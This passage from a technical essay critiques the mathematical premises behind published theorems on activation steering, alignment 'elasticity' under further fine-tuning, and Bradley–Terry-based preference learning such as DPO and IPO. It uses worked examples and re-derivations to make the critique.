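apart from a small correction for improbable tokens. Here k is the product of λ, σ and a constant from the proof. The number α, which is at most ½, reflects how evenly the wrong answers divide into those that gain on the correct one and those that lose ground to it. The random shifts of the third assumption normally produce some of each. Exponential growth makes the gains outweigh the losses, so the correct answer's share shrinks at large strengths. The bound holds with a probability that depends on the number of answers. For multiple-choice questions with four options this is only one half, and a separate argument covers the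 remaining cases.

According to the abstract, steering harms helpfulness "quadratically", but the quadratic term belongs to an upper bound on helpfulness, and without steering that bound is higher than the model's actual helpfulness. For a model that is right 60% of the time before steering, with k at 0.4 and α at its most favourable value of ½, the bound starts at 75%. It falls to 60% at a steering strength of about 3.5, so the theorem does not show any loss below that strength. At a strength of 10, the bound is 25%. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too high, and note that the excess is small for questions the model usually gets right.

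From the two theorems, they infer that steering is efficient at small strengths, because alignment rises linearly while helpfulness falls quadratically. Proving this would require a lower bound on helpfulness, but Theorem 2 gives an upper bound. A vector that destroyed all helpfulness at strength 1 would still satisfy the theorem. The case for gentle steering therefore depends on their measurements, which do support it for the models they tried. On three subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, the probability of a correct answer fell slowly at first. It was still fairly high at strength 2.5, where steering was strong enough to turn the average behaviour score from negative to positive.

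### Why the fitted curves are weak evidence

Wolf and colleagues present the agreement between measured and predicted curves as validation. The curves do have the predicted shapes, but near zero almost any theory would predict the same ones. A smooth function h can be approximated close to zero by

$$h(r)\approx h(0)+h'(0)\,r+\tfrac12\,h''(0)\,r^2$$

If helpfulness is highest without steering, the slope h′(0) is zero and the curve near r = 0 is generally close to a downward parabola. If the behaviour score has a nonzero slope at zero, the linear term dominates for small r and the curve looks like a straight line. Neither argument uses a margin or random shifts.

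For example, the functions cos x, e<sup>−x²/2</sup> and 1/(1 + x²/2) all peak at zero with the same curvature. At x = 0.3 their values are 0.955, 0.956 and 0.957, too close for an experiment on 100 questions to distinguish. At x = 2 they are −0.42, 0.14 and 0.33. The guarantee concerns large strengths, but data from small strengths can't show which function is right.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a parabola from different premises. They study cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and assume training has made it as low as possible. Steering can then only increase it, so the linear term vanishes and the increase is quadratic for small strengths. In their experiments, the loss did curve upwards around zero, but it levelled off at large strengths, where a parabola would have kept rising.

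The S-shape is only slightly more informative than the parabola. The behaviour score must stay between −1 and 1, so if it rises from near one end to near the other, it has to flatten at both. Choosing Δλ freely then makes a reasonable fit likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive a tanh-shaped curve, again from other premises.

To their credit, Wolf and colleagues also tested their premises separately. At small strengths, the change in the logits grew roughly in proportion to the strength, but they note that this would be expected from a first-order approximation. Their evidence for the third assumption is better. On unrelated questions, the ten most probable answers shifted to both sides of the correct one in a roughly bell-shaped pattern, which smoothness alone would not produce. The direct estimates of k, from 0.1 to 0.4, also overlap with the fitted ones, from 0.33 to 0.66. The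 margin, on which the guarantee depends, has the weakest support of the three assumptions.

### How often steering works on individual inputs

Other researchers have measured a quantity very close to the margin. Many steering experiments use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. With only one pair of good and bad answers, the worst pair and the average pair are the same, so the second assumption requires steering to increase the good answer's logit minus the bad one's. Researchers call an input *anti-steerable* if steering reduces this difference, and any such input is a direct counterexample to the assumption for that vector.

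Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large study of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two chat models on 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation was unrelated to the trait. Steering often worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, "A" or "B", even though they had balanced the labels when building the vectors.

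In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and seven ways of constructing the vector. All seven had a positive effect on average, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Neither study used Llama 2 13B, and the vectors were built somewhat differently, so the figures do not show how often the margin fails in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. They do show that a positive average is poor evidence for a margin on every request.

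Steering was more reliable in datasets where the activations for good and bad answers formed separate clusters along the steering direction than in those where the clusters overlapped. This supports the idea behind the second assumption, but only for some behaviours. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

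It may be possible to predict where steering will fail. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, built 24 families of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, and tested them on five models. At each layer, Billa applied the model's own output step early to the activations and measured how often it gave the right answer. The highest rate across layers predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in one model, while steering towards odd or even numbers typically raised it by less than 0.01. But the method needs carefully matched prompts. Across five more varied families, the correlation was only 0.18 and could easily have been chance.

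According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Raising the strength to 8 moved the logits for almost all of those prompts, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic. In such a case, a theorem about the logits of good and bad answers could be true even though the steered model was unusable.

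*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested steering on 12 simple language tasks and six models. Steering lowered the mean accuracy on a task in at most 1% of cases, and the mean improvement was between 25 and 41 percentage points. The paper notes that these averages are compatible with steering moving many individual examples in the wrong direction.

Even the average effect does not always carry over to other models or layers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods, including one that adds vectors to activations, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that on three of four tasks the standard vector, a difference between two averages, pointed the wrong way at most layers of the three models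 they studied. They built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, which may have added noise. They attribute the problem to the 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length that lies along directions in which tiny changes have large, erratic effects. Removing that part gave better text than the standard vector in all 25 conditions they compared.

A developer can still make a well-supported claim about averages. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose a layer and a strength for each of seven behaviours in four models, then tested those fixed settings on new data. The gains in behaviour carried over very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but preserving the models' other abilities was harder. Only 37.5% of the settings changed the behaviour as intended with a loss of at most one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks. The share rose to 72.7% when the limit was three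 points.

Some of the failures at the one-point limit may have occurred because the tests were small, since Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the limit. If a vector changed 5% of 1,500 answers, half for better and half for worse, the uncertainty alone would be about one point. But some settings that passed all three benchmarks still made the models worse at tasks that Raj had not used to choose the settings.

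## A distribution assumed, a law announced: the theorem that models resist alignment

Developers align models mostly by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can undo this alignment, sometimes with very little data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) use *elasticity* to mean a model's tendency to return, like a stretched spring, to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They report experiments in which this seems to happen. They also "formally deduce" from the theory of data compression that fine-tuning undermines alignment more than it undermines pretraining, "potentially by orders of magnitude". The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

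The theorem and the experiments should be judged separately. In the experiments, undoing fine-tuning was consistently easier than continuing it, though this has more than one possible explanation. The theorem depends on premises that do not describe any real training run, and its proof omits a term that determines the sign of the result.

### Models as compressors

A code saves space if it gives short codewords to common texts and long ones to rare texts. The ideal codeword for a text with probability q has log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits, so a text with probability 1/8 gets three bits. A language model's probabilities therefore define a code, and the better the model predicts a dataset, the shorter the coded dataset. Apart from a change of units, the average code length is the loss that developers minimise in training.

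Ji and colleagues use this connection to replace the language model with an idealised compressor. They reduce the vocabulary to two tokens, 0 and 1, so each response is a path down a tree, ending at a marker that carries the response's probability. They assume that a model with a limited number of parameters can represent only the top d layers of the tree. The compressor merges anything deeper into the node above it and encodes longer responses in pieces of d tokens.

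Suppose a dataset contains the response 0 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time, and 110 and 111 each an eighth of the time. If d is 2, the compressor merges 110 and 111 into 11, which then has a probability of a quarter. Huffman coding, a standard way of choosing codewords, gives one bit to 0 and two bits each to 10 and 11, for an average of 1.5 bits. The number of parameters affects the compressor only through d. The compressor has no layers or activations, and it uses the exact frequency of every node it keeps.

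To study fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues pool three datasets: the pretraining data D<sub>1</sub>, the alignment data D<sub>2</sub>, and some later fine-tuning data D<sub>3</sub>, which they call the perturbation. One code has to serve all three. If a response has probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> in the three datasets, its probability in the pool is an average weighted by their sizes:

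$$q=\frac{k\,p_1+p_2+l\,p_3}{k+1+l},\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The theorem is about the case where k is very large and l is very small.

### The theorem and the sentence about it

Let γ<sub>1</sub> be the average codeword length for the pretraining data, minus the length it would have if every response were equally likely. Let γ<sub>2</sub> be the same quantity for the alignment data. The theorem in the revised version of July 2025 is

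$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}<0,\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0,\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "of the same order of magnitude as". So as the perturbation grows, the codewords for the alignment data get longer, those for the pretraining data get slightly shorter, and the change for the alignment data is about k times as large. In an earlier version, which normalised the lengths differently, Ji and colleagues had both quantities increasing.

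After the theorem, the paper states that "we proved that LLMs have elasticity". It defines a model as elastic if a simple operation can bring it back to within a small distance of the model before alignment, using much less data than the alignment did. The theorem describes how the length of a code changes when a little data is added to a pool. It includes no operation on a model and no distance from the original one. Even if the proof is correct, experiments would still be needed to find out whether any language model meets the definition.

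The proof needs several premises:

- A single model fits all three datasets at once, exactly, down to depth d.
- The probabilities of the responses follow a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very common items, and its parameters are identical in all three datasets.
- The probability of a response in one dataset is independent of its probability in the others.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They note that the probabilities within one dataset cannot be strictly independent, because they add up to 1, and they treat independence as an approximation for trees with many leaves. They also write that, on the theoretical side, "the primary limitation of our work is our specification of the mass distribution", meaning the Pareto assumption, and they call for empirical studies of the distribution's true form. But they do not state this assumption in the sentence where they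 say they have proved elasticity.

### One pool, with no order of training

In practice, a company pretrains a model and then aligns it, and someone else may later fine-tune it again. The formula for the pool contains only the sizes of the datasets, so it would give the same result if the alignment data came first or if all the data were shuffled together. It also leaves out gradient descent, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

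Suppose that 10% of the responses to some dangerous request are refusals in the pretraining data, and 100% are refusals in the alignment data. If there is k = 100 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the probability of a refusal in the pooled data is (100 × 0.1 + 1)/101, or about 10.9%. A realistic k is much larger. Three trillion tokens of pretraining and 10,000 alignment examples of 100 tokens each give a k of three million. The pooled probability is then barely above 10%, so a model fitted this way was never aligned to begin with.

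In practice, fine-tuning can take a model from 10% refusals to nearly 100%, because each update depends on the data in use at the time, however much other data came before. Explaining why alignment is fragile therefore requires knowing how quickly later updates overwrite earlier ones. Assuming a single joint fit leaves that question out of the analysis.

Independence is also a restrictive assumption, although Ji and colleagues introduce it in the earlier version with the words "without loss of generality". Someone who fine-tunes a model to be harmful may pair the requests in the alignment data with the opposite responses. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues describe safe and unsafe samples as having "mutually conflicting" distributions, which would make the two datasets dependent. They also note that real datasets often share features, and they leave such datasets to future work.

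Researchers can measure this kind of dependence. Gan and colleagues describe the "data mixing laws" that Ye and colleagues fitted to small training runs in 2024. These formulas predict the loss on each kind of text from the proportions of every kind in the training mix, with a separate fitted number for the effect of each kind on each other kind. They are also empirical regularities, and they cover data mixed together, not data used in sequence, but a reader can see the numbers and test them on a new mix.

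### Redoing the limit

Readers can check the signs in the theorem with averages alone. Divide each response's probability by the average probability, and call the result x. A response with x = 2 is then twice as common as average, and the mean of x is 1 in each dataset. At the moment when someone starts to add perturbation data (l = 0), the two code lengths change at the rate

$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dl}=\frac{1}{k+1}-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_j}{k\,x_1+x_2}\right],\qquad j=1,2$$

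where 𝔼 is the mean over responses. The perturbation's own x<sub>3</sub> has dropped out because it is independent of the others and has a mean of 1. When k is large, the two means are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_1}{k\,x_1+x_2}\right]\approx\frac1k-\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x]}{k^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_2}{k\,x_1+x_2}\right]\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x]}{k}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\approx+\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x]-1}{k^2},\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}\approx-\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x]-1}{k}$$

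The mean of 1/x is greater than 1 whenever x varies around a mean of 1. For example, if x is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then 1/x is 2 or 2/3, with a mean of 4/3. So both signs are the opposite of those in the theorem.

The proof goes wrong where Ji and colleagues replace kx<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> with kx<sub>1</sub> while working out the rate for the pretraining data. This leaves 1/(k + 1) − 1/k, which is −1/(k(k + 1)) and therefore negative. The two terms of order 1/k almost cancel, so their difference is only of order 1/k². The neglected term, 𝔼[1/x]/k², is small when k is large, but it is of the same order as this difference and larger in magnitude.

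The example with x equal to 0.5 or 1.5 confirms this without any approximation. If k is 100, there are four equally likely cases:

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>/(100x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) | x<sub>2</sub>/(100x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009901 | 0.009901 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.009709 | 0.029126 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.009967 | 0.003322 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.009901 | 0.009901 |
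| Mean | | 0.009869 | 0.013063 |
| 1/101 minus the mean | | +0.000032 | −0.003162 |

The two rates in the last row show that the codewords for the pretraining data get slightly longer and those for the alignment data get shorter. Under the theorem's own premises, a small amount of unrelated fine-tuning therefore makes the alignment data *easier* to compress. This happens because the pooled code fits the pretraining data almost perfectly, and by assumption the pretraining data has nothing in common with the alignment data. Adding a third dataset dilutes the pretraining data and makes the pool a little more even, which helps the alignment data on average. Reversing the sign convention for γ would produce the printed inequalities, but they would then mean that the perturbation helps alignment.

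The factor of k does remain. In each of the four cases, and therefore in the mean, 100 times the third column plus the fourth equals 1, so dγ<sub>2</sub>/dl is exactly −k times dγ<sub>1</sub>/dl when l is zero. But this factor comes only from how code length is divided between the datasets. Before the perturbation, the pooled code is the best possible code for the first two datasets together, so a tiny change to it leaves their total length the same. Any change in one dataset's length is therefore offset by the other's, and the larger dataset spreads its change over k times as much data.

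The same relation holds for any small change to any model that optimally fits a large and a small dataset, whatever the data contain. It does not depend on the Pareto assumption, and it is the source of the "orders of magnitude" in the abstract. To a first approximation, the change must improve the model's fit to one of the two datasets, so the relation cannot be used to show that the fit to the alignment data gets worse.

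Ji and colleagues suggest using the theorem to calculate how much data a developer needs for a new alignment target without losing earlier ones, though they say the theory cannot yet describe real datasets well enough. With the signs reversed, the calculation would lead the developer to conclude that unrelated data protects the earlier targets.

### The Pareto assumption

In a Pareto distribution, every x is at least some minimum c, and the share of responses with x above a value t is (c/t)<sup>α</sup>. The lower the exponent α, the more the total probability is concentrated in a few very common responses.

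Ji and colleagues cite two works as evidence. One is by Mingard and colleagues (2021), who examine whether the usual training method for neural networks behaves like a Bayesian sampler. This concerns what training finds, and at most indirectly how often responses occur in a dataset. The other is by the linguist George Zipf. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language is about half as frequent as the most common one, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Compression of Power-Law Distributions*, describe this pattern as well known for English words and the outputs of many natural processes. But the assumption is about whole responses, or pieces of them d tokens long, and these need not follow the same curve as single words.

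If frequency were proportional to 1/rank, the number of words with frequency above t would be proportional to 1/t, so α would be 1. That would be a problem for the proof, because the mean of a Pareto distribution, αc/(α − 1), is infinite at α = 1, and the proof divides by α − 1.

Another formula in the proof divides by α − 2 and holds only if α is greater than 2. Frequencies would then have to fall more slowly than one over the square root of the rank. Since the mean of x is 1, the minimum c must equal (α − 1)/α, which is more than ½ when α is greater than 2. Every possible string of d tokens, including gibberish, would therefore occur more than half as often as the average string. In any real collection of text, nearly all long strings never occur.

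If α is between 1 and 2, the answer depends on whether k grows faster than l shrinks. Romer found a similar problem with limits in growth theory. The rates differ by exactly a factor of k when l = 0, but that factor can be far off even when l is very small. With an exponent of 1.5, a k of one million and a perturbation 1% the size of the alignment data, the rates differ by a factor of about 7,000 instead of one million.

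It is also hard to believe that the two distributions have identical parameters. Web pages, books and code vary widely, while an alignment dataset may contain thousands of refusals that begin with the same few words. Measuring both distributions would be fairly easy for short strings and would show whether a single α and c can describe them.

### Forward and inverse training

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. In the first set, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on the datasets Alpaca (following instructions), TruthfulQA (honesty) and Beavertails (safety). They saved each model after one third, two thirds and all of the fine-tuning, and collected each saved version's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones (*forward alignment*) and later versions on the responses of earlier ones (*inverse alignment*).

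Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For the first two versions of Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.1589 in the inverse direction and 0.2018 in the forward direction. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for two versions of the same model on TruthfulQA. The largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The 27 comparisons are not independent, since each pairing of a model and a dataset provides three of them from the same three saved versions.

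The two directions use different texts as targets, and some texts are easier to predict than others. If P is the distribution of the target responses and Q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

$$H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

where H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the responses are even to a perfect model. If an earlier version writes more predictable responses than a later one, inverse alignment will have a lower loss whether or not the model has any tendency to return to its earlier state.

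The published losses allow a fairer comparison in which both directions have the same target, the second version's responses. The first version is trained forward on them and the third is trained backward. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the forward loss is 0.2018 and the inverse loss is 0.1953, so most of the original gap disappears. But the inverse loss is lower in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and it averages about 0.015 lower across all nine. The original comparisons of neighbouring versions had a similar average gap, so the predictability of the responses probably does not explain the general result.

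An additional experiment on Llama2-7B supports the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues used KL divergence, which leaves out the entropy, to measure how far each direction of training moved the models. For the first two saved versions, the divergence was 0.4568 forward and 0.2796 inverse.

But the third version has also had three times as much fine-tuning as the first, and this extra practice at producing such responses could by itself make similar text easier to learn. Ji and colleagues consider a related explanation, *transfer learning*, in which training on one task helps with the next. They argue that if it were correct, the second version should learn the third version's responses more easily than the first version does, and that the Alpaca results do not support this. Yet for Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss is lower starting from the second version (0.2143) than from the first (0.2346),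 as transfer learning predicts. The two larger models contradict the prediction on Alpaca, but all three models agree with it on the other two datasets.

A better control would start both directions from models with equal amounts of fine-tuning. Researchers could, for instance, fine-tune the earlier version further on unrelated conversations until it had been trained on as many examples as the later one.

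### Rebound after opposite training

The second set of experiments bears more directly on the worry about safety. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training and tended to end up worse, a pattern Ji and colleagues call *rebound*. They found the same pattern on film reviews when they used four other training methods for the negative stage, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation.

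Those models fell faster partly because they started with a higher score, but that does not explain why they ended up lower. They may have been pulled towards pretraining, as Ji and colleagues propose. Practice may also be the explanation again. A model that has seen 10,000 film reviews has learned what the task looks like, so it may need fewer examples to learn that the reviews should now be hostile. The base model's own score would help to distinguish the two explanations. A model pulled towards pretraining should fall to about that score and then slow down, while a model that has simply learned to write hostile reviews can fall well below it.

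Another test measured the return to the base model directly. Ji and colleagues trained models on safe data and then on unsafe data until the KL divergence from the base model fell below 0.01:

| Safe examples | Unsafe examples needed, Llama2-7B | Unsafe examples needed, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 961 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 844 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 801 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 729 | 598 |

This experiment comes nearest to the paper's definition of elasticity. After 10,000 safe examples, Llama2-7B needed only 7% as many unsafe ones to return, which fits the definition well. After 1,000, it needed 96% as many, which fits poorly. Models with more safety training needed less data to return, even though they had moved slightly further from the base model. For Llama2-7B, the divergence before the unsafe training was 0.21 after 1,000 safe examples and 0.27 after 10,000.

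Rebound also grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and then levelled off more. Later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern in comparisons at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and at three earlier points. But larger and longer-trained models also tend to learn new tasks from fewer examples, so one would expect them to respond faster to negative data even without elasticity. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training on negative data first and positive data afterwards, the larger models again changed faster. If this is elasticity, harmful fine-tuning would be as easy to undo as alignment.

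The theorem does not predict these trends. Model size enters only through the depth d, which does not appear in the final formulas, and Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of its effect to future work. For pretraining data, the theorem implies the opposite of the observed trend. The rate of change for the alignment data is of order 1/k, or |D<sub>2</sub>|/|D<sub>1</sub>|, for each unit of l. Since l is |D<sub>3</sub>|/|D<sub>2</sub>|, each perturbing example has an effect proportional to 1/|D<sub>1</sub>|. Doubling the pretraining data should therefore halve each example's effect on the alignment data, whichever sign that effect has, but in the TinyLlama experiments, more pretraining made the models change faster.

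The most direct evidence for a pull towards pretraining would come from later training that does not teach the opposite behaviour. Negative reviews and unsafe answers do teach it, so a model can learn from them without any pull back towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. That data did not show the model how to be unsafe, so learning the new examples is not enough to explain the change, although ordinary forgetting might be.

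## Convenient models treated as facts: theorems about learning from preferences

Most theorems about learning from human comparisons assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, whereas only one paper makes the Pareto assumption behind the elasticity theorem. Developers also build the Bradley–Terry model into training. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It turns many choices between pairs of responses into one score per response, which is so convenient that people easily forget the model might be false.

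### What the model claims about people

Give each response to a prompt a score r. According to the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The difference in scores equals the *log-odds* of the preference, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

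This is an empirical claim because the differences between scores have to add up. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, odds of 4 to 1, and 80% prefer B to C. The odds for A over C must then be 16 to 1, or about 94%. A survey might well find 85% instead. That would not be odd, since people would still rank A first and C last on the whole, but no scores could reproduce all three percentages.

Sometimes the scores cannot get the order right. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who memorised the three majorities would predict a random annotator's choice correctly two times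 in three. Each annotator is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their answers are pooled, as they usually are in preference datasets.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for every three responses. In the cycle they sum to about 2.1, and in the example with 80%, 80% and 85% they sum to about 1.0. The average squared sum, which Wills and colleagues call the *triangle-curl*, limits how well any method based on scores can predict the choices. In the cycle, such a method can reach a loss no lower than 0.69, while a predictor that can treat each pair separately can reach 0.64. A larger network does not narrow this gap, because the preferences themselves cause it.

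### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages, and developers use the Bradley–Terry formula in the first, to fit the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second stage. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective. For a given prompt, the developer wants the distribution π over responses that maximises

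$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training and β sets the price of moving away from it. A standard calculation gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be solved for the reward:

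$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so Z cancels:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

The developer then replaces π* with the language model and adjusts its parameters until this formula gives a high probability to the choices the annotators made. For example, suppose the model initially gives A and B a probability of 50% each, and 80% of people prefer A. The best model then gives A a probability of 80% when β is 1, and 94% when β is 0.5.

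The result is that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum. As a statement about real language models, it needs four premises:

- The preference model: people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula says.
- The policy class: the network can produce the distribution π*. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that chooses responses.)
- Coverage: the comparisons include every response that matters.
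- Exact optimisation: both methods reach their best solution, with enough data to know the true preference rates.

Rafailov and colleagues openly introduce their preference model as "a popular choice", but their assumption about the policy class is much less visible. Their first theorem states that, "under mild assumptions", any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be written in DPO's form for some model π. They conclude that DPO trains models "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". This is correct if π can be any probability distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some distributions.

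The coverage premise is easy to violate. If annotators compare only A and B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives 99% of its probability to a third response can have the same loss as one that never gives that response.

In an appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first posted in October 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and reward-based training share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as best-fitting scores exist. Both methods then fit the same wrong scores. In the three-way cycle, both leave the language model unchanged. A false preference model therefore does not make the two methods' optima differ, but it does undermine the claim that either one learns what people prefer.

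### When the annotators all agree

Best-fitting scores do not always exist. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 100% only if the difference in scores is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that B's probability in the optimal model is then zero for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect.

With β at 5 and both responses starting at 50%, an 80% preference for A raises its probability to only 57%, and a 99% preference raises it to 71%, but a unanimous preference raises it abruptly to 100%. A dataset can be unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and if only one annotator sees each pair, every pair is unanimous.

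Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why two-stage training may suffer less from this. In practice, reward models never reach infinite scores, because developers regularise them and they fit the data imperfectly. The two-stage method therefore benefits from not meeting the assumption of exact optimisation. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. With two responses, a unanimous preference and a penalty weight of 1, IPO raises the probability of the preferred response, A, from 50% to 62%. They compared IPO with DPO on toy problems with three or four responses and no language model. When the data compared each pair of three responses once, with consistent results, DPO, unlike IPO, put all the probability on the winner at every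 penalty weight they tried.

One of their results needs a different explanation. With four responses, DPO favoured a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. They attribute this to the 99% win rate. But if all pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average win rate, which puts first the response that beats each of the others 75% of the time. IPO chose that response, and DPO would too with exact optimisation, so the difference must come from the sampling or the training.

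Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the main point on five families of language models. They derived how the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses changes during training. With clean labels, it grows without limit under DPO, though only logarithmically with training time, and settles at a fixed value under IPO. With 5% of the labels flipped, DPO's log-ratio also settles, at about 29 when β is 0.1. The measurements had the predicted shapes, though the researchers had to fit one number to connect their theory, which covers only two responses, to full training. DPO does tend toward the collapse that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe, but a run that stops after a few thousand steps gets only part of the way there.

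### A policy that cannot express the optimum

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the premise about the policy class. They show that DPO selects the reward function closest to the true one from those the network can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when the network cannot express the true reward, and the outcome then depends on which pairs the developer collected.

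Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e<sup>θ</sup>, e<sup>−θ</sup> and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Everything else is ideal. People follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, the optimisation is perfect, and all three responses start out equally likely. With β set to 1, the results are as follows.

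| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Two-stage training with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A is better than C and raises the probability of A. This lowers the probability of B, the best response, and leaves the model worse than it was before training. With balanced data, DPO improves the model, but by less than half as much as two-stage training does.

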